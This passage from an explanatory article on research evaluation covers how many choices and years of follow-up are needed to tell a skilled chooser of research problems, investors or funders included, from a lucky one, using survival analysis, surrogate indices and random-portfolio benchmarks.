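Past performance is therefore a poor guide to a firm's skill. A venture capital firm with five past funds and a top-quarter record has a 37% chance of being in the top quarter for skill, compared with 25% if records were pure luck. For buyout firms, which take over established companies, the chance is 47%. Korteweg and Sørensen estimate that investors would need to see at least 25 past funds to identify a top-quarter venture firm with reasonable certainty. Even after 50 funds, more than any firm in the data had managed, the chance would be 53%.

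Telling a venture firm one standard deviation above average from an average one, with 80% power, takes about 430 funds from each firm. The same comparison between scientists, described above, took 18 to 70 papers from each.

Korteweg and Sørensen also found that about 44% of the apparent persistence in firms' returns came from overlap between their funds. A firm usually starts its next fund before the last one has finished. Two funds of the same firm overlap by about six years on average and share the same market conditions during that time, so their returns are linked. Korteweg and Sørensen advise investors to look beyond returns, at individual deals and at how a firm makes its decisions.

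### A ceiling on prediction

Even a perfect chooser could not foresee every result, because some of the luck comes after the choice. *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems* estimates how much of success is predictable in the spread of links on Twitter, where the data are unusually good. The researchers tried to predict how often users would pass on each of 852 million posts, using only information available beforehand. Their best model explained 48% of the variance. A model using only the past success of the person posting did almost as well, while the content explained less than 5%.

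To find out whether better data would help, they simulated posts spreading through a network of seven million users, where they knew everything in advance, including how infectious each post was. When all posts were equally infectious, this perfect knowledge explained 93% of the variance in how far they spread. When infectiousness varied by 15%, it explained only 60%. This is probably because more variation produces a few very infectious posts, which spread furthest and least predictably. Errors in estimating infectiousness also reduced the explained share. With equally infectious posts, raising the error from 20% to 30% cut the share from 80% to less than 60%.

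Research differs from Twitter, so this result may not carry over, and a few extreme results can greatly change the explained share of variance. But if the most promising research problems are also the least predictable, the ceiling may be low for choosers of research too. Even so, the earlier example of a doubled breakthrough rate showed that a low ceiling does much more to delay telling a good chooser from a lucky one than to reduce the good chooser's value.

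## How many years of follow-up are needed

The length of a test depends on how quickly the choosers pick problems and how long the results take to appear. A person would need centuries to make thousands of choices. An AI system could make them in a day, but the results would still take time to appear.

### The vetting period

Sornette, Wheatley and Cauwels (2019), in *The fair reward problem*, give a rule for how long to watch people before trusting their records, a time they call the *vetting period*. Suppose that skill raises the logarithm of a person's success by μ each year, and that luck scatters it with a standard deviation of σ over one year. After T years, skill has added μT. Good and bad luck partly cancel, so luck has typically moved the result by only σ√T. The two are equal at

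T* = (σ / μ)²

Halving skill (μ) or doubling luck (σ) makes T* four times as long. For investments with a μ of 5–10% and a σ of 20–30% a year, Sornette and colleagues put T* between 4 and 36 years. For a chooser of research problems, μ grows in proportion to the number of independent choices per year, while σ grows with the square root of that number, so doubling the number of choices halves T*.

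A record of length T* is still weak evidence. Over that period, the expected gain from skill equals only one standard deviation of luck, so a skilled investor has a 16% chance of showing a loss. A test against a known benchmark with 80% power needs 2.80 standard deviations, which takes 7.85 times as long, or 31 to 283 years. Even that may be too short, because when gains compound, luck lowers the typical growth rate by σ²/2, a term that Sornette and colleagues omit because they consider it small. With μ at 5% and σ at 30%, the term is 4.5%, which cuts the growth rate to 0.5% and raises T* from 36 years to 3,600.

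In their simulations, people near the middle of the ranking were the best picks when the vetting period was shorter than T*, because the top was full of lucky risk-takers. But the picks were scored by skill divided by luck, which penalises large swings in either direction. A research funder who picked from the middle would reject the bold choosers who find breakthroughs.

Adding even one intermediate measurement helped identify the risk-takers, but measuring more often does not shorten the wait for evidence of skill. In this model, the estimate of μ depends only on where the record starts and ends, so monthly reviews improve the estimate of σ but not that of μ.

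### From choices to years

Breakthroughs also take time to become visible. Let F(t) be the share of eventual breakthroughs that people can recognise within t years of the choice. If a chooser makes r choices a year, and a share p of them eventually become breakthroughs, then

expected breakthroughs visible by year T = p × r × ∫₀ᵀ F(s) ds

The simplest assumption is an exponential delay, where each breakthrough still to come has the same chance of appearing in any year. If the average delay is m years, F(t) = 1 − e^(−t/m), and the integral is

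T − m × (1 − e^(−T/m))

In a long test, the delay therefore adds about m years.

Suppose again that one chooser has a breakthrough rate of 1% and the other 2%, and that delays average ten years. A test with 80% power needs about 68 visible breakthroughs between them, so we solve

0.03 × r × (T − 10 × (1 − e^(−T/10))) = 68

The table gives the resulting number of years, and the number for other delays that also average ten years. In the two-stage column, a project takes five years on average to produce its result, and other people take another five to recognise its importance.

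| Choices per chooser per year | No delay | Exponential delay | Two-stage delay | Exactly ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 453 | 463 | 463 | 463 |
| 50 | 45 | 55 | 55 | 55 |
| 500 | 4.5 | 11 | 13 | 14.5 |
| 5,000 | 0.5 | 3 | 5 | 10.5 |

If the base rate is already known, about 1,000 choices from one chooser are enough, and the 55 years fall to about 30.

Making more choices each year shortens the test, but with diminishing returns. If delays are exponentially distributed, going from 50 choices a year to 5,000 makes the test only 17 times shorter. In a short test, the number of visible breakthroughs grows roughly with the square of the test's length, because a longer test includes more choices and gives them more time to mature. Halving the length of a short test therefore takes about four times as many choices a year.

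At 5,000 choices a year, the follow-up needed ranges from 3 to 10.5 years across different assumptions about how delays are distributed, even though the average delay is the same in each. At that volume, the time needed depends mainly on how many breakthroughs appear almost at once, and the exponential assumption puts that number on the high side.

An AI system could also make all its choices on the first day. Suppose two systems each make about 4,500 choices, twice as many as the test would need if breakthroughs appeared without delay. The test then has enough data once half of the breakthroughs have appeared. If the delays are exponentially distributed with a mean of ten years, that takes 6.9 years.

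### What an early verdict measures

After three years at 5,000 choices a year, only about 14% of the breakthroughs those choices will eventually produce have appeared. This doesn't matter if both choosers' breakthroughs take equally long to appear. If they don't, the test partly measures how quickly each chooser's breakthroughs appear.

Suppose 2% of a patient chooser's problems lead to breakthroughs, after an average of 20 years, while 1% of a quick chooser's do, after an average of five. After three years, the patient chooser has about 21 visible breakthroughs and the quick one about 37. In a two-sided test at the 5% level, the quick chooser would come out significantly better about half the time, even though the patient chooser's problems are twice as likely to succeed. The patient chooser takes 21 years to catch up in visible breakthroughs.

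The calculation also assumes that somebody works on every chosen problem. A chooser who makes 5,000 choices a year therefore needs 5,000 projects a year, slightly more than the roughly 4,700 NIH grants a year in the large analysis of reviewers' scores. If an AI system proposes 5,000 problems a year and laboratories pursue only 50 of them, the test takes 55 years instead of three.

### Choices that have no result yet

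At any date, many choices have neither become breakthroughs nor clearly failed. Counting them as failures penalises anyone who started recently. If 1% of choices eventually become breakthroughs, and these take ten years on average, a chooser who has worked steadily for 20 years will have a success rate of 0.57% so far, and an equally good one who started five years ago will have 0.21%. It also penalises anyone who picks problems that take longer to produce breakthroughs. If two choosers have both worked steadily for ten years and each has an eventual success rate of 1%, the one whose breakthroughs take 20 years on average will have 0.21% so far, and the one whose breakthroughs take five years will have 0.57%.

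Leaving out the unresolved choices is no better, because the remaining ones would be mostly successes. Breakthroughs can be dated, but researchers often abandon a failed line of research without announcing it, so many failures would be left out as unresolved.

Statisticians call a choice *censored* if it had not produced a breakthrough by the time follow-up ended. The *Kaplan–Meier* method uses each choice for as long as it was followed. Suppose a chooser made 100 choices 15 years ago and another 100 five years ago. Each batch produced one breakthrough in its first five years, and the older batch then produced one more. So 198 of the 200 choices went five years without a breakthrough, and 98 of the 99 remaining older choices went another ten. Multiplying the two shares gives 98%, so the estimated 15-year breakthrough rate is 2%, compared with a raw rate of 3 out of 200, or 1.5%.

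The *log-rank test* compares two choosers in the same way. Whenever a breakthrough appears, say seven years after the choice, the tester counts how many of each chooser's choices were still under observation at seven years. If one chooser had 300 and the other 100, and they are equally good, there is a 75% chance that the breakthrough came from one of the first chooser's choices. Adding up these chances over all the breakthroughs gives the number expected for each chooser, and the tester checks whether the actual numbers differ from these by more than luck would explain.

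Its sample-size formula counts events, not choices. As *Event-driven type design for clinical trials with recurrent events* (2026) explains, the required number depends only on the size of the effect, the significance level and the power. For two choosers with equal numbers of choices, it is

breakthroughs needed, both records together = 4 × 7.85 / (ln R)²

where R is the *hazard ratio*, the ratio between the two choosers' chances that a choice still waiting becomes a breakthrough in a given year. For R = 2, the formula gives 65. It is slightly too low when one side has more events than the other. *Sample size and power calculations for causal inference with time-to-event outcomes* (2026) derives a correction for a closely related test, which here multiplies the number by about 1.125. The result is 73, close to the 72 that an exact count requires.

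As with breakthroughs, the sample size is the number of events needed divided by the share of cases that will have one. In a heart-failure example from *Empirical comparison of win ratio and joint frailty models* (2025), the trial needs 1,156 events, and about 54% of patients would have one during the trial, so it needs about 2,100 patients.

The formula also assumes that R stays the same as choices age. In the example of the patient and quick choosers, the patient one's choices are half as likely as the quick one's to succeed in the first year, but more likely from about the fifth year on. The log-rank test adds up these early and late differences, which partly cancel. It is safer to fix a horizon in advance and compare the shares of choices that became breakthroughs by then. The horizon has to be long, because the patient chooser's share doesn't overtake the quick chooser's until 12 years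 after the choice. Even at 20 years, the shares are 1.3% for the patient chooser and 1.0% for the quick one, not yet two to one.

Censoring must also be unrelated to a project's prospects. If a funder stops following projects that look unpromising, the estimated breakthrough rate will be too high. A tester who checks the results every year and stops at the first significant difference will raise too many false alarms. *The Anytime-Valid Logrank Test* (2020) provides a version of the logrank test that allows continuous checking.

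### How long research takes to show its value

Citations are the best-recorded sign of delay. Wang, Song and Barabási (2013), in *Quantifying Long-term Scientific Impact*, modelled how a paper collects them. Papers with many citations attract more, papers differ in a lasting "fitness" λ, and interest fades as they age. Together, these give

citations by year t = 30 × (e^(λ × A(t)) − 1)

where A(t) rises from 0 to 1 along a cumulative lognormal curve. Wang and colleagues define a paper's *impact time* as roughly the year when A reaches one half, and describe it as the time a paper takes to collect the bulk of its citations. For the *New England Journal of Medicine* it was about three years. For the journal *Cell*, it rose from 2.4 years to 4 between 1996 and the mid-2000s.

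These impact times understate the wait for the most important papers, because the more citations a paper will eventually have, the smaller the share it has by its impact time. By the formula, a paper with λ = 1 has 38% of its eventual 52 citations at that point, while a typical *New England Journal* paper from 2005, with λ = 3.33, has only 16% of its eventual 800 or so.

With five years of data, the model's prediction range contained the actual citation count at year 30 for 93.5% of the physics papers that Wang and colleagues tested. But breakthroughs are so rare that all of them could be among the other 6.5%. Reia and Fontanari (2021), in *Long-term Scientific Impact Revisited*, followed 4,669 physics papers from the 1960s for 50 years and sorted them by how early their citations arrived. After two years, the 374 slowest papers had about as many citations as the others, but only 7% of their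 own 50-year total. Each had about a 60% chance of ending up among the most cited tenth, so this group supplied nearly half of the top papers despite being 8% of the sample. Even with ten years of data, the model's 50-year predictions for this group were wrong by about 40% on average.

Reia and Fontanari included only papers with at least ten citations in their first five years, so they missed the slowest starters. Ke, Ferrara and colleagues (2015), in *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science*, looked for those among 22 million papers. For each paper, they drew a straight line from its citation count in the first year to its count in the peak year, and added up how far its yearly citations fell below that line. The scores show no clear gap between ordinary papers and "sleeping beauties". Many papers became highly influential more than 50 years after publication, and one by the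 statistician Karl Pearson, from 1901, did so after more than a century.

*Dormitory of Physical and Engineering Sciences* (2015) describes earlier work which found that the chance of awakening after a deep sleep falls as a power law with the length of the sleep. An exponential eventually falls faster than a power law. If delays are exponential with an average of ten years, 0.7% of breakthroughs appear after year 50. If the share still to appear after t years is instead 1/(1 + t/10)², the average delay is the same, but 2.8% appear after year 50.

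A paper can also have delayed recognition in patents but not in other papers, or the reverse. *Comparing scientific and technological impact of biomedical research* (2018) scored papers for both kinds of delay and found a correlation of only 0.09 between the scores, so a funder who wants useful inventions can't rely on the timing of academic citations.

Delays are much longer for Nobel Prizes. *The Nobel Prize delay* (Becattini, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2014) measured the time from a discovery's publication to its prize.

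| | Within 10 years, before 1940 | Within 10 years, after 1985 | Over 20 years, before 1940 | Over 20 years, after 1985 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | 61% | 15% | 11% | 60% |
| Chemistry | 48% | 18% | 15% | 52% |
| Physiology or medicine | 45% | 9% | 24% | 49% |

Over the decade to 2023, the average wait for a Nobel Prize was 30 years in chemistry and 26 in medicine, according to Scientific American's *Nobel Prizes Are Taking Longer to Award Groundbreaking Research*. The 2026 science prizes went to work that was two to four decades old, according to Shoba (2026), *The 2026 science Nobels went to decades-old discoveries*. If delays in the earlier table averaged 30 years instead of ten, the exponential column would rise from 55, 11 and 3 years to 73, 18 and 5. Quick recognition is rarer than an exponential delay implies. If delays were exponential, with 60% of physics prizes taking more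 than 20 years, 23% would come within ten, but the actual share is 15%.

These figures overstate how long a discovery takes to prove its worth, because a Nobel Prize can come long afterwards and only a few discoveries can win each year. But they also leave out the years between choosing a problem and publishing the result. The delay also depends on the kind of problem. *Two Types of Natural Kind Discovery* (2025) found that the Nobel Committee took more than twice as long to reward discoveries that scientists observed before they understood them as it did to reward those they predicted first. A chooser who likes unexplained anomalies would therefore look worse for longer.

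Measurements for machine learning are much scarcer, but the 2024 Nobel Prizes suggest a wide range of delays. *664位自然科学类诺奖得主，走过了怎样的基础研究之路* (杜 and 王, 2026) lists John Hopfield and Geoffrey Hinton among that year's physics laureates, and Demis Hassabis and John Jumper among the chemistry laureates. Hopfield's best-known neural network dates from 1982, 42 years before the prize, while the AlphaFold 2 system for predicting protein structures came about four years before. Two prizes can't establish a distribution, and they leave out every idea that hasn't yet been recognized.

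### When an early measurement can replace the outcome

If the final payoff takes decades, a tester may use a proxy such as citations after two years. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) describes how to combine several early measurements into one proxy. The analyst uses older cases with known outcomes to learn how to predict the final outcome from the early measurements. The prediction for each new case is its *surrogate index*, and the difference between two groups' average indexes estimates the difference in their final outcomes.

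To compare choosers, the method needs three conditions. First, the choosers' projects must not differ in unrecorded ways that affect the results, such as the skill of the people who carry them out. Second, once we know a project's early measurements and recorded background, also knowing who chose it must not improve our prediction of its final payoff. This condition is called *surrogacy*. Third, early measurements must predict payoffs as well for the new projects as they did for the old ones.

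Athey and colleagues tested the method on a job-training programme in California. Employment in the first six quarters was enough to estimate the effect on average employment over nine years, with standard errors 35% smaller than those from the nine-year data. Matching that precision with the nine-year data would take 2.4 times as many participants. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) explains that the estimate is more precise because the index discards variation in the long-term outcome that is unrelated to the treatment.

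Here is an invented example of how much a proxy can help. In past data, 10% of choices are early hits, meaning they have many citations after two years. Of the early hits, 4% become breakthroughs, compared with 0.67% of the rest, for an overall rate of 1%. Suppose a better chooser has a 2% breakthrough rate entirely because 40% of its choices are early hits. Distinguishing 40% from 10% takes about 30 choices per chooser and two years of follow-up, while distinguishing 2% from 1% by counting breakthroughs takes 2,300 choices per chooser and decades.

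The same index can favour the wrong chooser. Suppose one chooser picks fashionable problems. Early hits make up 20% of its choices, but fashion brings citations whether or not a problem leads to a breakthrough, so its true breakthrough rate is still 1%. A patient chooser has the usual 10% of early hits, but more of its other choices succeed decades later, and its true rate is 2%. The index predicts a rate of 1.33% for the fashionable chooser and 1% for the patient one. The test would wrongly show the fashionable chooser to be better 80% of the time with 200 choices each, and 98% of the time with 400.

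Surrogacy fails in this example because an early hit means something different depending on who chose the problem. The tester can't detect this from the data available at the time. Athey and colleagues note that surrogacy has no testable implications when the old cases don't record the treatment (here, who made the choice) and the new ones lack final outcomes. Hidden causes can also mislead the tester. If famous laboratories attract citations both early and late, the old data will exaggerate how much an early citation matters. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) explains that such confounding makes estimates of long-term effects too large, and can even hide a long-term loss behind a short-term gain.

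Online platforms have the most experience with proxies. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 26 experts, who largely agreed that short-term and long-term effects rarely differ in direction. In one exception, Facebook switched off some of its quality filters for a random group of users, who were more active by most measures after a month but less active after two years. The experts thought such reversals were more likely when a change affects the quality of content, and a chooser of research problems is also supposed to improve quality.

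A proxy can also agree with the final result most of the time and still miss many successes. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool*, compared 14-day predictions with 63-day results in 200 experiments at Netflix. The conclusions agreed about 95% of the time, but the predictions identified only 65% to 79% of the changes Netflix would have launched based on the 63-day results. If 1% of research projects produced breakthroughs, a proxy that never predicted one would be right 99% of the time.

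*Evaluation of Surrogate Endpoints Based on Meta-Analysis with Surrogate Indices* (2025) recommends evaluating a proxy before it replaces the outcome, by comparing effects on the proxy and the outcome across many trials. Netflix needed only nine weeks for each comparison. The same check for research, including for any test that scores AI systems by citations, would require looking at choices that many different choosers made decades ago and seeing whether those who led on early citations also led on breakthroughs.

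## Scoring a whole portfolio against random selection

A tester who knows what became of the problems a chooser passed over can compare the chooser's whole portfolio with portfolios picked at random from the same candidate pool. The tester then doesn't need a rival chooser for comparison and doesn't have to judge whether any single choice was wise.

### Building the random benchmark

The tester lists every problem the chooser could have selected at the time, including those that later came to nothing. For each real choice, a computer draws a random problem from the same year and field, which gives a random portfolio of the same size and mix. It repeats this thousands of times and scores every portfolio the same way. The share of random portfolios that score at least as high as the real one is the p-value.

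Suppose a pool of 1,000 problems contains ten breakthroughs, and a chooser picks 20 problems. About 82% of random portfolios of 20 contain no breakthrough, 17% contain one, and 1.6% contain two or more. Two breakthroughs and 18 failures is therefore a result that luck alone rarely produces. The same result would not be enough to show that the chooser is better than a rival who found none. But even the comparison with random selection misses most good choosers. Someone twice as good as chance finds at least two breakthroughs in 20 choices only 6% of the time.

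Matching by field can greatly change how a portfolio scores. *The Leiden Ranking 2011/2012* (Waltman, Calero-Medina and colleagues, 2012) compared 500 universities by the citations to their papers. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) ranked third, with an average of 14.46 citations per paper, and the University of Massachusetts Medical School ranked fourth, with 14.37. But medical papers attract more citations than engineering papers. When each paper's citations were compared with the world average for its field and year, MIT scored 2.17 and ranked first, while the medical school scored 1.40 and ranked fiftieth.

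Matching by field also has a drawback, because picking the right field can be part of a chooser's skill. A physicist who moved into a field just before it took off gets no credit for the move if every random draw comes from that field. A tester can run the comparison twice, matching first by date alone and then by date and field. If the chooser's lead shrinks in the second comparison, some of that lead came from the choice of field.

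The random portfolios should also be as concentrated as the real one. In the earlier example of twenty bets on one paradigm, comparing them with twenty unrelated problems would make luck look like skill. The computer should first draw a random paradigm, then twenty problems within it. *Probabilistic Modeling of Venture Capital Portfolio Outliers* (Sakamoto, Koyluoglu and colleagues, 2026) adapts a banking model of loan defaults to venture investments that share risks such as the stock market and the industry. It finds that the expected number of big successes is not enough to evaluate a portfolio, because shared risks change the chances of having none, one or several.

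### Adding up choices creates no information

A portfolio's total contains the same evidence as its separate choices, though it can look stronger. If a chooser has a breakthrough rate of 2% and the known base rate is 1%, the chooser averages 0.4 breakthroughs per portfolio of 20, and random selection averages 0.2. By the usual formula, a test with 80% power needs 49 such portfolios, or 980 choices, which matches the roughly 1,000 needed when the tester counts choices one by one.

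Even in a large portfolio, a single item can greatly change the total. Every university in the Leiden Ranking had thousands of papers, yet the University of Göttingen came second in the world on average citations, relative to field and year, because of one paper. That paper, published in 2008, had over 16,000 citations by the end of 2010. Waltman and colleagues calculated that without it, the university's score would have fallen from 2.04 to 1.09 and its rank from 2nd to 219th. Göttingen ranked 238th by the share of its papers among the most cited 10% in their fields.

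Scherer and Harhoff concluded that the total return on even a large number of supported projects varies substantially. If payoffs follow an exact power law with α = 1.5, the largest of 100 payoffs averages 19% of the expected total, and the largest of 10,000 still averages 4%.

### Which score to use

A tester can score a portfolio by adding up the payoffs, capping each payoff before adding them up, counting the breakthroughs, or averaging the logarithms of the payoffs. The table compares these scores by the number of choices one chooser needs for a test with 80% power against a known benchmark. It assumes that ordinary choices have lognormal payoffs with an average of 1 and s = 1, that 1% of choices have payoffs 100 times as large, and that a payoff above 20 counts as a breakthrough.

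| Score | All payoffs 50% larger | Twice as many very large payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 2,800 | 2,700 |
| Total, each payoff capped at 100 | 1,100 | 1,300 |
| Number of breakthroughs | 35,000 | 1,200 |
| Average logarithm | 58 | 4,700 |

The two kinds of advantage raise the chooser's average payoff by the same amount, about half, but the best score for one is a poor score for the other. The capped total does fairly well on both. A cap still rewards a large success more than a small one, while preventing a single payoff of 10,000 from deciding the comparison. The cost is that a chooser whose special talent is finding payoffs of 10,000 gets no credit for it. (The figures for the uncapped total are rough because the payoffs are so skewed.)

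Thelwall (2015), in *The precision of the arithmetic mean, geometric mean and percentiles*, ran a similar comparison by simulation. He drew citation counts for pairs of countries from lognormal distributions with equal spread and slightly different typical values, and checked how often each score distinguished the two countries.

| Score | 5,000 papers worldwide | 50,000 papers worldwide |
|---|---|---|
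| Geometric mean | 44% | 84% |
| Arithmetic mean | 31% | 79% |
| Share in the top 10% | 22% | 74% |
| Share in the top 1% | under 1% | 41% |

The geometric mean is the average logarithm converted back into citations, so its lead agrees with the first column of the previous table. Thelwall recommends it only when the two distributions have equal spread, and he cites earlier research that found countries differ mainly in their share of very highly cited papers. If choosers of research problems also differ in that way, the second column applies, where the average logarithm is the worst of the four scores.

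Another score is the share of a field's breakthroughs that a chooser captured. For a portfolio of fixed size, this is the number captured divided by a constant, so it has the same power as a count. When portfolios differ in size, larger ones tend to score higher. In the pool of 1,000 problems with ten breakthroughs, a funder who backs 500 problems and captures eight breakthroughs scores 80%, while one who backs 20 and captures two scores 20%. But the second result is harder to get by chance, since only 1.6% of random portfolios of 20 do as well, compared with about 5% of random portfolios of 500 for the first. The share captured is the right measure of how much a funder contributed to a field, but judging how well the funder chose requires a comparison with random portfolios of the same size.

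The tester has to pick the score before seeing the results. With four scores to choose from afterwards, the chance that at least one gives a false alarm at the 5% level can approach 20%.

### Do venture capitalists beat random draws?

In *Do Venture Capitalists Beat Random Allocation?*, Knicker, Bouchaud and Benzaquen (2026) applied the method to 8,249 investors and 26,522 startups founded between 2010 and 2022. (The startup total adds up three funding stages, so it may count some startups more than once.) They measured each investment by a multiple, the amount the startup raised in its next round divided by the amount it raised in the current one. A startup that raised no further round within three years got a multiple of zero. An investor's score was the average multiple of their portfolio.

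One study compared each investor's portfolio with 1,000 random ones, built by replacing every deal with a random deal from the same year, industry and region. The real and random portfolios had very similar distributions of outcomes. In about 18% of the real portfolios, no startup raised another round, roughly two percentage points lower than in the random ones. Real portfolios with average multiples of 5 or more were no more common than expected by chance.

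The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which finds the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, detected a small difference in the investors' favour in the lower part of the range. That result depends on counting startups that raised no further funding round as failures. The test found no reliable difference in the upper part.

They also compared each investor with the result that chance would give at the same rank. If F(M) is the share of random portfolios with a multiple of at most M, and ρ(M) is the corresponding density, then the k-th best of N random portfolios has a multiple of M with a probability density proportional to

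(1 − F(M))^(k−1) × ρ(M) × F(M)^(N−k)

The first factor accounts for the k − 1 portfolios that did better, and the last for the N − k that did worse. This method compares the top investor with the best of thousands of random portfolios, so it allows for how lucky the best of many is likely to be. The top investors did no better than the best random portfolios, and often did slightly worse.

The benchmark for the best results may be too demanding because the computer could draw the same startup twice for one portfolio, which real investors can't do in a single round. Suppose a group of 20 deals contains one startup with a multiple of 100 and 19 with a multiple of 1. A real portfolio of two deals averages at most 50.5, but a random pair has a 1 in 400 chance of averaging 100.

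A more basic problem is that all the random draws come from deals that investors in the data made. Knicker and colleagues note that this gives the random portfolios the same average as the real ones by construction. The investors as a group can't beat this benchmark, even if they all choose far better than random picks among startups looking for money. The comparison can show only whether some investors are better than others, because those differences would spread the real results more widely than the random ones.

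The test has little power to show even that. If skill accounts for 3.5% of the variance in log results, as Korteweg and Sørensen estimated for venture firms, and the log results roughly follow a bell curve, their spread is only 1.8% wider than luck alone would make it. The largest gap between the two cumulative distributions is about 0.4 percentage points, but with 8,249 investors the gap must be about 1.5 points to reach significance. Detecting the difference with 80% power would take roughly 100,000 investors. With 8,249, the test would reliably detect skill only if it accounted for at least about an eighth of the variance. The result is good evidence against large differences in skill between investors, but only weak evidence against differences as small as those Korteweg and Sørensen found. Harvey and Liu found the same weakness in Fama and French's test of mutual funds.

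The outcome measure adds noise and perhaps bias, because it uses the size of the next funding round rather than the investor's return. A startup has a multiple of zero if it became profitable and never needed more money, or if a large company bought it before it raised another round. A skilled investor would look for successes like these. Knicker and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits, and say that their results do not settle whether individual managers have skill.

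An appendix applies a similar method to far more data, about 460,000 observations from 2,810 stock analysts. Shuffling the forecast errors among analysts who covered the same company hardly changed the distribution of their average errors. Low power is a less convincing explanation for this result, because there are more than 160 observations per analyst.

### Lists sealed in advance

When a benchmark is built from past data, people can adjust the pool, the score or the method until the chooser looks good. *Sealed bets on emerging research topics* (Gracia, 2026) proposes a protocol that prevents most of these adjustments. The forecaster fixes the date, the candidate pool, the length of the list and the rule for judging it before anyone can know the outcome. A cryptographic fingerprint of the list, a short code that would change if anyone altered the file, then goes on the public record. The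 fingerprint proves that the list existed on that date, but the list stays secret until it is judged.

Gracia's lists contain 20 biomedical topics each. A topic is a "champion" if its yearly paper count at least triples from the year before the list's date, and reaches 100, by the third year after that date. A topic is a "failure" if the count falls by 30% or more. The protocol reports both champions and failures, because a method can find more champions by accepting more failures. On six past lists with 120 places in all, ranking topics by their recent growth found 22 champions, compared with 1.8 for topics drawn at random from the whole literature. But it also picked 47 failures, compared with 10.3 for the random draw.

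Gracia then tested a detector, a computer program that looks for emerging topics, on the same six years, 2017 to 2022.

| 120 places, 2017–2022 | Champions | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| Random draw from all tracked topics | 1.8 | 10.3 |
| Random draw from the detector's candidates | 26.7 | 15.1 |
| Detector's list | 85 | 3 |
| Highest possible | 114 | |

The first two rows show that the detector's advantage over random selection depends heavily on the candidate pool. It found 47 times as many champions as a random draw from all topics, but only 3.2 times as many as a random draw from its own shortlist. Gracia uses the second comparison, which tests the final ranking but not how the shortlist was drawn up. The ceiling is 114 because some years had fewer than 20 champions among the candidates. The detector got two thirds of the way from chance to that ceiling.

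These results are weak evidence that the detector can predict anything. Gracia developed it over several months, when the outcomes for 2017 to 2022 were already known. It belongs to Loxyn, a company that sells its lists and in which Gracia has a financial interest. Neither the detector's specification nor its candidate pool is public. Some checks reduce the suspicion of overfitting. Gracia shuffled the outcomes 20,000 times, each time keeping the best of all the methods on trial, and never got more than 47 champions. The detector also found at least 2.5 times as many champions as chance under nine other versions of the rule. But the shuffling covers only the methods Gracia recorded, and the 85 places contain only 59 distinct topics, so they are not 85 separate successes.

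The forward test is still to come. Gracia has sealed six lists, two of which come from exactly the program that produced the 85 champions. He will judge one of these two in early 2029 and the other in early 2030. The first has a weakness because he sealed it 15 months after the date it applies to, when the 2025 literature was already complete. He sealed the second about three months after its date.

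A list of 20 topics is enough for a useful test. At the historical rate, random selection would yield about 4.5 champions, and nine or more would be statistically significant. If the detector maintains its past rate of 71%, it will almost certainly reach nine. If its true rate is 40%, still nearly twice the historical rate, it has only about a 40% chance of reaching nine. A test this small can work because more than one in five candidates become champions, and they do so within three years. Breakthroughs are rarer and take longer to appear. A topic can also triple its papers by being fashionable.

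### Eight research funders under the same rule

Gracia also applied the rule to eight funders. For each funder and year, he took up to 20 candidate topics, choosing those named in the largest number of its grants. The brackets give 95% intervals.

| | Became champions | Became failures |
|---|---|---|
| Random draw from the candidates | 22.3% | 12.6% |
| UK Research and Innovation | 35.8% [27.8–44.7] | 14.2% [9.0–21.5] |
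| European Commission | 35.8% [27.8–44.7] | 10.0% [5.8–16.7] |
| Chan Zuckerberg Initiative | 34.8% [22.7–49.2] | 21.7% [12.3–35.6] |
| Wellcome | 28.8% [21.2–37.9] | 15.3% [9.8–23.2] |
| French National Research Agency | 27.4% [20.1–36.3] | 20.4% [14.0–28.7] |
| US National Science Foundation | 25.8% [18.8–34.3] | 16.7% [11.1–24.3] |
| US National Institutes of Health | 20.8% [14.5–28.9] | 14.2% [9.0–21.5] |
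| Gates Foundation | 20.8% [14.1–29.4] | 18.9% [12.6–27.4] |
| Detector's list | 70.8% [62.2–78.2] | 2.5% [0.9–7.1] |

Only the first three funders have intervals that lie above chance, and the third barely does. The intervals are probably too narrow, because they assume that every place is independent, but the same topic can appear in several years. The two leading funders each have 43 champions in 120 places, where chance gives about 27. If the places were independent, this would be clear evidence of better than random selection, even after a Bonferroni correction for eight funders. But if repeated topics halve the effective number of choices, the result is no longer significant after the correction.

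The gap between the detector and the funders is too large to be chance, but as Gracia himself says, it is not evidence that the detector chooses better. A grant counted only if its text contained the exact name of a topic, and researchers often describe a new topic before it has a settled name. Funders also aim for cures and knowledge, not growth in the number of papers. Most of a funder's grants probably name established topics, which have less room to triple.

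The funders were also early. The detector's champions had 63 distinct names, and the National Institutes of Health had named 56 of them in a grant before the detector listed them, typically by almost five years. But the agency funds so many topics that its grants were not concentrated on the eventual champions. Candidates it had already funded became champions at nearly the same rate as all candidates (20.8% against 20.2%).

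### When nobody pursues the rejected problems

Each of these benchmarks relies on someone else pursuing what the chooser passed over. Other investors financed the startups, and other scientists wrote about the topics. Rejected grant applications often have no outcomes to compare, so a funder who wants this comparison has to fund some applications at random.

Stafford, Rombach and colleagues (2023), in *Where next for partial randomisation of research funding?*, worked out what a trial would involve, using a British health research programme as their example. Applications that pass a quality check would be randomly assigned to either the usual committee or a lottery, and the trial would compare how much the funded studies in the two groups benefit patients. Detecting a difference of 0.4 standard deviations with 90% power would take 132 funded studies in each group, or 1,320 applications in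 total if one in five succeeds. At 180 applications a year, allocating the grants would take 7.3 years. (The example seems to describe four panels with 60 applications each, or 240 a year, which would shorten this to 5.5 years.) Allowing ten more years for research, approval and use, they expect final results in about year 17.

That estimate assumes a fairly large difference in an outcome with a stable standard deviation. If the committee instead doubled a 1% breakthrough rate, the trial would need about 2,300 funded studies per group even at 80% power. That would require 23,000 applications, which would take 128 years to allocate at 180 a year. Stafford and colleagues consider fundamental breakthroughs an impractical outcome for such a trial because of the delay alone.

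They also suggest "shadow experiments", in which the committee decides as usual while a computer simulates every result that a lottery could have produced. This is the same random benchmark as before, and it takes almost no extra resources. But it works only for outcomes that exist on the day of the decision, such as the mix of applicants who win grants.

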